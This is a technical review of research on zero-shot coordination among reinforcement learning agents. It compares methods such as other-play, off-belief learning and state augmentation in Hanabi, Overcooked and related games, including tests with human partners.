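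In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 possible relabellings, but the ranks are not, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. During training, each agent sees every game through its own random relabelling of the colours, so one player's red hint may reach the other as blue. The agents then stop earning points by using a code in which red means "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using several network designs. Two of the methods added the auxiliary task of predicting whether the agent's own cards were playable, safe to discard or unknown.

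| Method | With training partner | With separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised the score with strangers about sixfold and barely lowered it with training partners. This is good evidence that incompatible colour codes caused much of the original failure, and that the codes weren't especially efficient. It isn't conclusive, because relabelling also makes the partner's behaviour more varied, so the agent encounters situations it would otherwise miss. Card prediction alone helped even more. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on grounded information.

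### What other-play leaves in place

Other-play removes only codes that treat interchangeable things differently. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code is as arbitrary as the red code, but relabelling the colours doesn't change it.

Agents can also use ranks to get round the restriction. According to *Off-Belief Learning*, other-play agents in Hanabi consistently learn to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. They scored an average of 4.05 when paired with an agent that the researchers had steered towards colour hints early in training.

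Hu and colleagues also ran a small test with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but each deck was played by a different person with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. These averages include the points a team had when it ran out of lives, although the published rules would score those games as zero. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two.

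The self-play agent in this test scored an average of 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. So an agent can coordinate well with agents from other runs of its own training method and still coordinate poorly with people.

### Reading past actions as if they were random

Off-belief learning changes what the agent may infer from the partner's past actions, rather than relabelling the partner. The method starts with a fixed base policy, π₀, which usually acts at random. The agent then learns a new policy, π₁, assuming that π₀ produced every action so far and that everyone will follow π₁ from now on.

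Let τⁱ be what player i has seen and done, and τ a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. B_{π₀}(τⁱ) gives the probability of each full history if everyone had followed π₀. The value of player i's position is then

V^{π₀→π₁}(τⁱ) = E_{τ∼B_{π₀}(τⁱ)} [ V^{π₁}(τ) ]

Q^{π₀→π₁} is the corresponding value of taking a particular action first. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

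π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q^{π₀→π₁}(a | τⁱ) / T) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q^{π₀→π₁}(a′ | τⁱ) / T)

A lower value of T makes the agent choose the best action more consistently.

A toy game called Cat-Dog shows what this achieves. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light or leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain 0.5.

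A pair trained together in self-play learns a code for the light and scores 10. But half of the pairs use "on" to mean cat and the other half use it to mean dog, so agents from different pairs score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest.

Now apply off-belief learning with a random base policy:

1. Bob sees the light on. A random Alice would turn it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so each pet still has a probability of 0.5. Guessing is worth 0 on average, so Bob declines and takes 0.5.
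2. Alice expects this, so using the light is worth 0.5 to her. Ending the game is worth 1.
3. If she removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet for himself and guesses correctly, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. Alice removes the barrier.

The pair scores 5, and so do strangers who trained with the same method. Off-belief learning achieves this by treating only past actions as random. If Alice simply trained with a random Bob, he would still act at random after seeing the pet. Removing the barrier would then lose her nearly 5 points on average, so she would end the game instead.

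*Off-Belief Learning* proves that in turn-based games, a given π₀ and T lead to only one possible π₁, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. If players move simultaneously, as in Overcooked, the proof applies only after the designer puts their moves in some order, and that order can change the result.

### From facts back to conventions

For Hanabi, the researchers trained a second network to predict a player's hidden cards, assuming that the base policy had made all the moves. At each training step, the agent drew a possible hand from these predictions, simulated its own action and its partner's reply, and learned from the result.

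The policy learned from a random base is level 1. That policy is then the base policy for level 2, and so on. A level 2 agent expects hints to be useful as well as true. If its partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner has seen a reason against the move.

The table gives average two-player scores. The rank-hinting agent came from one of the other-play runs, which gives other-play an advantage in that column. The imitator learned from recorded games between people.

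| Agent | Training partner | Same method, trained separately | Rank-hinting agent | Colour-hinting agent | Imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

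Level 1 agents scored almost 21 points without conventions, and knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. But learning both usually takes two hints, and hints are scarce, so by playing from facts alone they scored about 3 points less than level 4 agents.

Level 1 agents did worst with the rank-hinting partner, scoring about half as much as they did with each other. Two misunderstandings are likely. When the partner gives a rank hint that means "play this card", the level 1 agent learns only the rank and may wait. When the level 1 agent gives a rank hint to share a fact, the partner may play the card and lose a life. The second mistake is more damaging, and it means an agent that reads nothing into its partner's signals can still send signals that the partner misreads. The average scores don't show which mistake was more common, but researchers could find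 out by counting how many of the team's lives each player lost.

Repeating the process recovers most of the lost points, but it also makes the agent's conventions more specific. Scores with the colour-hinting partner kept rising up to level 4, while those with the rank-hinting partner fell after level 2, so there may be no level that suits every partner.

### Learning the symmetries

Other-play works only if the designer can list the game's symmetries. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, let agents discover them. Each agent trains several good policies, freezes them, and searches for a relabelling φ of actions and observations that keeps their scores high:

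φ* = arg max E_{π∼Π′} [ J(φ(π)) ]

Π′ is the set of frozen policies. The agent then uses the best relabellings it finds for other-play.

This search can find relabellings that aren't symmetries of the rules. Suppose two players score a point immediately if they both choose action 0, and a point one step later if they both choose action 1. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so ordinary other-play doesn't account for the swap. But the total reward is the same either way, so some pairs will settle on 0 and others on 1, and a player from one kind of pair will fail to coordinate with a player from the other.

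In Hanabi, agents trained with standard PPO scored 4.02 with partners they had not trained with. Other-play with all 120 colour relabellings raised this to 8.61, and other-play with just 11 learned relabellings raised it to 21.64. Scores with training partners stayed between 23.7 and 24.1. The comparison probably overstates the general advantage of learned symmetries, since Hu and colleagues had reached 22.07 with the known symmetries, using a different learning algorithm and the card-prediction task.

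The results were weaker in one OvercookedV2 kitchen. The average score with strangers rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with training partners fell from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap between the two narrowed mostly because the agents became worse at the task.

Muglich and colleagues also describe a lever game that shows where relabelling stops helping. Two players choose among three identical levers, see each other's choice, and choose again, with a point for each match. If they match in the first round, both should repeat their choice, since switching would mean guessing between the other two levers. If they don't match, both should move to the one lever neither has used. Other-play finds this plan, but off-belief learning doesn't, because whoever moves second in each round assumes the other player has just chosen at random. No lever then looks better than another.

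Other-play also fails when there are only two levers. After both agents choose the same lever, switching identifies a single lever just as repeating does, so either plan works if both agents follow it. Some training runs produce agents that repeat and others produce agents that switch. Other-play can't prevent this because no relabelling of the levers turns repeating into switching.

### Keeping agents from committing too early

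*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that a much simpler change was enough to make Hanabi agents compatible. PPO usually includes a small bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable an agent's choices are. The researchers increased this bonus during training, then had the trained agents always take their most probable action.

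A game in which each player picks one of three actions illustrates the idea. If both pick the first, or both pick the second, they score 2. If one picks the first and the other the second, they score −2. If either player picks the third, they score 1. Agents with a small bonus soon settle on the first or second action, depending on chance. With a large bonus, the partner stays close to random for longer. Against a fully random partner, the first two actions average 0.33 points each and the third averages 1, so agents learn to prefer the third in every training run.

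Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough bonus, every training run leads to the same policy, and that this policy treats interchangeable things alike. The proof assumes exact calculations and a separate entry for every possible history, which isn't feasible in a game as large as Hanabi. But the effect there was very strong:

| Entropy setting, two-player Hanabi | With training partner | With separately trained partner |
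|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The second result is slightly better than the 24.30 the same researchers obtained with off-belief learning. It also shows that agents in this game can learn signals that are both efficient and compatible. Those signals could still be conventions, as long as every run learns the same ones. Agents without memory, which see only the latest observation, needed a larger bonus to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that these agents have to rely on more specialized codes.

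The method fails when good play requires near certainty about the partner. In one version of Cat-Dog, removing the barrier deducts 3 points. If Bob always guesses, Alice should remove it only if he is right more than 70% of the time. In another version, removing it deducts 8 points, and Bob has to be right more than 95% of the time. A bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary codes makes Bob too unreliable to reach 95%, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point instead of removing the barrier, which could earn 2.

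### When hints can be false

Off-belief learning can rely on the hints in Hanabi because they are always true. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) tested the same methods in a card game without that guarantee. Players have to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and either reveals a hint card or places one on a face-down card. A hint may show several colours, and the card under it may have none of them. Players can end the game early for a much higher score, but they score zero or slightly below if the cards aren't correctly grouped.

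The main tests used nine cards and two players, and the agents could always see the colours of cards they had already looked at. The last two columns show how often the team had grouped the cards correctly when an agent ended the game early.

| Method | Score with training partner | Score with stranger | Early endings won, training partner | Early endings won, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
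| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 89% | 78% |

Other-play did best here, rather than high entropy as with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi. Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7, but the sample is too small for a precise comparison.

The early endings are some of the clearest evidence of misplaced confidence. When paired with a stranger, self-play agents ended the game early less often than with their training partner, but they were wrong half the time when they did. They may have misread the stranger's moves and hints, and they may also have reached card arrangements they rarely saw in training.

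Off-belief learning has a problem in Yōkai because a hint from a random base policy carries no information about the card underneath. A random player would place a hint on any card, whereas in Hanabi even a random hint correctly identifies a colour or rank. The method also takes more computation in Yōkai, because the training procedure has to simulate four steps per turn.

Other-play's results depended heavily on the choice of symmetries. Agents trained with relabelled colours alone scored 7.6 with their training partners but only 2.1 with strangers. They could still agree on where to gather the cards, and a partner with a different sense of direction would misinterpret that convention. Rotating the board for each agent raised the score with strangers to 4.8, whether or not the colours were also relabelled.

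Ruhdorfer and colleagues also used linear probes to predict card colours from the agents' memory. The probes were less accurate when agents played with strangers, which the researchers interpret as a breakdown in the agents' beliefs about the cards. But they had trained the probes on games between agents that had trained together, so the probes may fail on games with strangers even if the agents still represent the colours in some other way.

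### Do separate implementations agree?

Zero-shot coordination is meant for designers who work independently, but most of these tests use one program and change only the random seed. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested other-play in Yōkai with 22 variants of the training program. The variants differed in details such as the type of memory, the learning-rate schedule and how the network's weights were initialized. They trained eight agents with each variant and dropped the 11 variants whose agents played poorly with their training partners.

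Among the remaining agents, strangers from the same variant averaged 4.89 and strangers from different variants averaged 4.85. This suggests that programming details matter little, at least for one method in one game. But the variants all used the same set of symmetries, which independent designers would have to choose for themselves. The earlier Yōkai results suggest that this choice matters more. A designer who included only the colour symmetries would produce agents that don't work well even with each other.

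### Partners who play like people

Agents that agree with each other may still have conventions that people don't share. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built stand-ins for human Hanabi players to test this on a larger scale. They collected 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live, in which the players followed a shared set of strategies called the H-Group conventions.

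The researchers first trained networks to imitate the recorded moves. These imitators often played poorly in positions that weren't in the recordings, and scored zero in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves. The researchers then improved them with reinforcement learning, penalizing them for departing from the original imitators' choices. The finished stand-ins scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. On new recordings, their first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitators' first choice did.

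The table shows how several agents scored with the two-player stand-ins.

| Agent | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitator of 1,858 human games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Stand-ins with each other | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning came first without using any human data. An agent trained with an imitator of the full set of games scored 22.59, so detailed knowledge of the players' conventions added only about 1.5 points. This suggests that a player can work out many of those conventions by assuming that hints are true and useful.

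Other-play's median score was much higher than its average, so it probably did well in most games and lost all its lives in a sizeable minority. This would happen if a few signals meant something quite different to the two players, but Dizdarević and colleagues didn't trace the losses to particular signals. The low self-play score is harder to interpret, because it came from a single training run of an agent without memory. DeepSeek-R1, a language model not trained specifically for Hanabi, averaged 9.91 even when its instructions described the conventions.

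The stand-ins are still programs, and they represent one community of experienced players. Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people each play four games with each of two agents and rate them as teammates (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025). Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings. The other-play agent was rated no higher than a program with hand-written rules, although it had the best average score when the researchers paired it with a range of other AI agents. Several of those agents were trained with methods from the same family as its own, which may have helped it.

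People could also press a button when an agent's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after an agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues suggest that such moves help explain other-play's low ratings. These moves may be part of the reason, but in games between AI agents, the other-play agent made them only slightly more often than the level 4 off-belief agent (1.2% compared with 1.0%).

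Experienced people also find it hard to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), agents trained on human games outscored experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi when playing with a varied group of partners, but the experts had a clear lead when playing with other experts.

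## Do agents fail with new partners because they misread cues or because the situation is unfamiliar?

In Hanabi, agents often fail with new partners because the same hint means different things to different players. Agents trained in the original Overcooked kitchens can also do much worse with partners from other training runs, even though both cooks can see everything and neither has private information to signal.

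Agents may fail with new partners because their conventions are incompatible. A cook that has always gone round the kitchen clockwise expects its partner to do the same, and misreads a partner that goes the other way. Or agents may fail because of poor state coverage, meaning that they met too few of the possible situations in training. For example, a new partner might leave a plate on an unusual counter. This does no harm in itself, but the agent has never trained with a plate there and stops making progress.

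An agent can score low with new partners because it misreads their cues or because the situation is unfamiliar, so a low score is weak evidence of misread cues until researchers rule out unfamiliarity. Gessler and colleagues add a third possible explanation, that some training runs produce poor players.

### Early tests of robustness

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering. They placed trained cooks in situations with an obvious right response and counted how often the cooks gave it. The tests fell into three groups:

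- In tests of state robustness, the right response doesn't depend on who the partner is. For example, a finished soup is sitting on a counter, and the cook should deliver it.
- In tests of agent robustness, it does depend on the partner. A partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, so the cook should get out of its way.
- Other tests of agent robustness also require memory. A partner has stopped moving, and the cook should notice and take over its work.

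None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on the first group, 95% on the second and 75% on the third, so higher scores were possible.

Knott and colleagues then trained agents on games that started from positions in recordings of two people playing. The agents did better on tests with unusual positions and on tests with unusual partners, which suggests that some of their apparent trouble with partners came from unfamiliar positions. But their average reward with a separate set of partner programs stayed the same or fell, depending on the kind of partner used in training.

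### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues designed a variant of the Cat-Dog game in which agents fail with strangers even though there is nothing to misread. Alice sees the pet and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and has to guess the pet, for the same gain or loss of 10 points. If the buttons are numbered from 0 and Alice presses button a, the number of the bulb is

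bulb = 2a + pet

where pet is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. An even bulb therefore always means a cat, and an odd one always means a dog, whichever button Alice presses.

Suppose Alice always presses button 3 in training, which lights bulb 6 or 7, and Bob learns the right answer for each. He is then paired with a new Alice who always presses button 5, which lights bulb 10 or 11. If Bob has learned a separate answer for each bulb, he has none for these two and can only guess.

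Ten pairs of agents trained in self-play. They succeeded with their training partners but failed to coordinate with players from other pairs. A Bob that had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

The self-play Bobs failed because they had not seen enough bulbs, but what they had learned was correct. Bulb 6 gives grounded information because it means a cat no matter who pressed the button. In Hu and colleagues' lever game, by contrast, both players know all ten levers but fail because they have settled on different ones. Either unfamiliarity or conflicting conventions can therefore explain a complete failure, though a kitchen may involve both.

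### Practising other agents' situations

To measure how much state coverage matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with a method they call state augmentation:

1. Every agent plays with every other agent, and the researchers save every tenth state of these games.
2. Each agent trains with a copy of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The researchers repeat both steps ten times over the course of training.

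The agents train for as many steps as ordinary self-play agents and never learn while playing with a different agent. They therefore practise in situations that unfamiliar agents create, but always with a partner that behaves as they do.

| Kitchen | Standard: training partner | Standard: stranger | Gap | Augmented: training partner | Augmented: stranger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
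| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap. In the other three, scores with new partners improved a lot, and no pairing of augmented agents failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the failure, and that this makes the original Overcooked unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

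### How much does coverage explain?

State augmentation removed 87% of the gap between scores with training partners and scores with new partners in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. By this measure, it removed "most" of the gap in only two of the three kitchens. But this measure understates the improvement in Coordination Ring, because the augmented agents also scored higher with their training partners. They scored 198 with new partners, nearly as much as the standard agents scored with their training partners (214).

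Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in skill. In Coordination Ring, about half the augmented agents scored about as well with their training partners as standard agents did, while some found better strategies worth about 300 points. Suppose five agents score 210, five score 300, and every pair does only as well as its weaker member. The average would be 255 with training partners and 230 with strangers, a gap of 25 points without any misunderstanding.

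The spread between pairings is harder to interpret. In Coordination Ring, some standard agents did as well with a stranger as with their training partner, while many other pairings delivered only a few soups. Gessler and colleagues think there were two equally good strategies, perhaps the two directions round the ring. If five agents went each way, 20 of the 45 possible pairings would match. With 214 points for a match and none for a mismatch, the average would be 95, close to the observed 96. But the standard deviation would be about 106, compared with the reported 72, so the pairings didn't simply score either 214 or zero.

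That pattern looks like a clash of conventions, but one that agents could overcome, since every pairing of augmented agents managed to work together. In a fully visible kitchen, a cook can see which way its partner is moving and adjust, if it has learned how. Other evidence, including the tiny action coupling that Tessera and colleagues measured in these kitchens, doesn't settle how rigid the conventions were.

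The ten agents in the tests were the same ten whose games supplied the starting states, so each had practised in the kinds of situation its test partners created. A partner from outside the group might create situations the agent had not practised, so the result may not generalize to such partners.

The size of the gap also depends on how the agents are trained. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained self-play agents for the same kitchens and found gaps of 246 points in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination and 126 in Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, where the earlier study found almost none, the gap was 66. They raised the score with strangers in Coordination Ring from 41 to 316 by adding training partners that avoided certain states. These partners create new situations but also have new habits, so the improvement doesn't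 favour either explanation.

### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that state coverage would not be enough. They tested three kinds of kitchen, each with a smaller and a larger version. In all of them, some cooks can't see the recipe and have to find out about it another way:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, at a cost.
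- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks get a signal when they deliver the right soup. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback, so the uninformed cook has only its partner's behaviour to go on.

Each cook sees two squares in every direction and starts in a random place. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, a cook could ignore its partner and alternate between the two recipes.

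The researchers compared self-play and state augmentation with two methods designed for unfamiliar partners. Their version of other-play relabelled the two recipe ingredients. For fictitious co-play, they trained an agent with eight self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. The table shows the average score with a training partner, then with a stranger.

| Kitchen | Self-play | State-augmented | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
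|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

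No method came close to closing the gap while still playing well. Other-play raised scores with strangers in most kitchens, but often only to about zero. Only fictitious co-play averaged above zero with strangers in every kitchen, but its agents scored poorly with everyone. Gessler and colleagues suggest a larger group of training partners might help. Scores also varied widely between pairings, with standard deviations of up to 124 points, so small differences between methods mean little.

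State augmentation helped most clearly in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where it cut the gap from 138 to 54. In that kitchen, the ingredients in the pot reveal the recipe no matter who added them, so an agent mainly needs practice in recognizing them. In the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen, the gap went from 220 to 230, even though the agents had practised in each other's situations. The contrast is good evidence that state coverage doesn't solve the problem of arbitrary codes.

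Recordings of the games support this. When self-play agents played with strangers, their middle-counter code for the recipe failed, and they either stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup.

Stalling suggests that an agent is lost, while a wrong delivery suggests that it has misread a signal. An agent that did nothing would score about zero, so the average of −81 means that wrong deliveries outnumbered right ones by about four per game. Misreading could explain these errors, but so could ignoring the partner. The recipe changes only after a correct delivery, so an agent that always made the same soup could lose 20 points again and again. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether the wrong soup matched what the signal had meant to the agent's training partner.

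### When one change fits both explanations

Benintendi and colleagues later returned to the simple Demo Cook kitchen and centred each agent's limited view on its cook. The original set-up showed that view at the cook's actual position on a map of the whole kitchen. With the centred view, other-play agents scored 117 with strangers, compared with 47 in the original study, and ordinary self-play agents scored 104, compared with 36. The two set-ups also differed in other details, but the researchers attribute the improvement in other-play to the centred view.

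The proposed explanation is that agents using the original map had formed extra conventions tied to fixed positions. That may be true, but a view centred on the cook also makes situations more familiar. A pot two squares to the left now looks the same wherever the cook is standing, so practice in one part of the kitchen carries over to another. Centring the view could have removed those conventions, improved state coverage, or both.

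Agents can also fail in an unfamiliar place even when they share all their conventions with their partner. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with copies of themselves in new kitchens, including mirrored, rotated and squeezed versions of a simple layout. Scores fluctuated widely, although mirroring and rotation don't change what the cooks need to do. Wide experience doesn't guarantee shared conventions, however. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained across many kitchens still acted differently in the same Counter Circuit situation.

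### One failure seen from two sides

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of an agent whose training partner always brings onions from the right. If a person brings them from the left, the agent may not react properly. The person has both broken the agent's convention and created a situation that the agent never practised.

The two problems can still be defined separately. Let o be everything the agent observes at some moment, and b the partner's next action. In training, the agent meets o with frequency d(o), and its partner then does b with probability p(b | o). A new partner can change either one:

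- The situation is unfamiliar if d(o) was close to zero in training but is substantial with the new partner.
- The agent misreads its partner if d(o) was substantial in training but p(b | o) is now different, and the agent acts on the old probabilities.

State augmentation is meant to change only d(o). The partner is still a copy of the agent, so p(b | o) reflects the agent's own habits. If a cook's copy turns left before fetching a plate, more varied starting positions won't teach the cook that other partners turn left before fetching onions.

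But changing d(o) can affect misreading indirectly. A network may respond to one feature of o, such as the partner's facing direction, instead of the whole observation. How well that feature predicts the partner's next action depends on which situations come up in training. Starting games from unusual states may break the link between direction and action, and relying on direction would then help the agent less. Suau and colleagues' policy confounding is the reverse case, in which a narrow set of situations makes a false link look reliable.

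A misread cue can also create an unfamiliar situation. Suppose two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen have learned to go in opposite directions. They meet head-on, each expecting the other to turn round. If neither has been in this situation before, they may stay stuck for the rest of the game. After state augmentation, they have practised getting out of it and lose only a few steps. The score improves greatly, although each cook still misread the other. The improvement therefore shows how much better agents cope with such situations, not how often misread cues cause them.

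An unfamiliar situation can itself become a cue. To get a varied set of agents, Sarkar and colleagues rewarded new agents for scoring well with their own partners and badly with existing agents. This can lead to "handshakes", actions that agents use to tell their own partners from strangers. For example, a cook puts a plate in a strange place at the start of the game. Its own partner picks the plate up, but a stranger leaves it there, and the cook then sabotages the game.

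To prevent this, the researchers started some games with a mixture of actions from familiar and unfamiliar partners, then switched without warning to ordinary self-play. The cook could no longer tell from an odd situation that it should sabotage the game. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) proposes that starting simulated self-play games from states reached with strangers has a similar effect. This method closely resembles state augmentation, but its purpose is to change how agents respond to cues about who their partner is.

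### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the explanations, researchers could change what a cue predicts while keeping the situation familiar. Take again the cook whose training partner nearly always faces left on onion trips and right on plate trips. The researchers would record the training games and choose moments in which both directions were common, with everything else in the kitchen the same. They would then pair the cook with four versions of its partner:

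| | Familiar situation | Unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction predicts the usual trip | The original training partner | A partner that also leaves plates on counters never used in training |
| Direction predicts the opposite trip | A partner that faces left before plates and right before onions | A partner with both changes |

The partner with reversed directions is the critical test because the cook sees only what it has seen many times before at the moment of choice, but the cue now points to the wrong trip. If the cook fails because of poor coverage, it should do fairly well with this partner and struggle with the one that leaves plates in odd places. If it fails because it misreads cues, it should struggle with this partner and do fairly well with the other.

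The kind of mistake also matters. If direction predicted the trip correctly 95% of the time in training, a cook that relies on it should now anticipate the right trip only 5% of the time. A cook that was merely confused would be right about half the time. The researchers should score only the cook's first choice after the cue, because a mistake there could soon lead to an unfamiliar situation, such as both cooks holding plates.

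Researchers should also repeat the experiment with state-augmented cooks. If augmentation only exposes the cooks to more situations, it should help with the oddly placed plates but not with the reversed directions. If it helps with both, it has also made the cooks less dependent on the cue.

No published study appears to have run this experiment, though several have done parts of it. The Button Game changes the situation but not what the cue means. Grupen changed a cue inside the networks of trained cooking agents but didn't pair the agents with new partners. Knott and colleagues tested states and partners separately but didn't measure how familiar each test situation was or reverse what a cue predicted.

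## Does training with varied partners and settings help, including with people?

Training with varied partners should weaken incidental cues, because a habit that differs between partners stops predicting what the next one will do. Take the cook whose training partner faced left on 95% of onion trips and 5% of plate trips, while the item it carried predicted the trip correctly 80% of the time. Suppose the cook now trains with a pool of partners. A share s of them have this habit, and the rest have the opposite one. If the cook treats "left" as a sign of an onion trip, it is right with probability

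0.95s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.9s

Direction is a better cue than the carried item only when s is above five sixths. In an evenly split pool, direction is right half the time, so the cook should go by the item.

A small pool may not be varied enough. If each partner is equally likely to pick up either of two habits, all of them will share the same one 25% of the time in a pool of three and about 3% of the time in a pool of six. And if the kitchen's layout encourages a habit, every partner may have it, however large the pool.

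A cook with memory can learn to use the cue again. Suppose it sees a new partner from the evenly split pool make one trip and assumes the partner has the habit that trip suggests. Direction then predicts the next trip correctly 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. So training with varied partners keeps the cook from building one partner's habit into its weights, but it also rewards the cook for learning each new partner's habit during the game.

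Varying the kitchen should affect different habits than varying the partner. If the pots keep moving, a cook can't always use the top one, but it can still turn left before every plate. If its only partner is a copy of itself, the copy will have the same habit in every kitchen.

### Agents that had never met a person

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained only with other agents to agents trained with a network that imitated people's moves. The network learned from about half of the roughly 16 games recorded in each kitchen. Sixty people, recruited online, each played in all five original kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the network scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the remaining two.

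They had also lost some of the fixed habits of self-play. They used both pots in the kitchen where self-play agents used only the top one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to the soup.

The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out how to get a stubborn agent to perform well, which a simulated person could not do. A score with a person therefore reflects how well each reads the other.

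The imitator was also more erratic than a self-play agent, so it may have helped only by creating more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because of a test with a planning program. The planner works out a new joint plan at every step, so it doesn't need to have seen a situation before. It still did much worse with a simulated person than with a copy of itself, largely because its plans assumed that its partner would move with perfect efficiency. This is good evidence that wrong assumptions about a partner can hurt coordination by themselves. But the planner was practical in only two kitchens, and its designers supplied its assumptions, so they weren't learned in training.

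They left open the possibility that a single agent trained on arbitrary kitchens would have to learn more general ways of coordinating, and that self-play might then work better with people.

### Many partners, some of them bad at the game

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a varied set of simulated partners. In their method, fictitious co-play, they first trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all of these partners. The partners' weights stayed fixed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

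Training several agents together doesn't have the same effect. Strouse and colleagues point out that agents that share a reward tend to end up playing alike if they train with one another.

To see which kind of variety mattered, the researchers trained another agent with only the 32 fully trained partners. The table gives the average number of soups per game.

| Tested with | Trained with all versions | Trained with fully trained partners only |
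|---|---|---|
| An imitator of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The second agent also trained with 32 partners that had learned their habits separately, yet it delivered fewer than half as many soups with the imitator as the first. Evidently, either varied habits were not enough or the 32 experts were too alike. Weaker partners could help by leaving objects in odd places, which gives the agent practice in unusual situations. Their habits are also less reliable, so the agent gains less from depending on them. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

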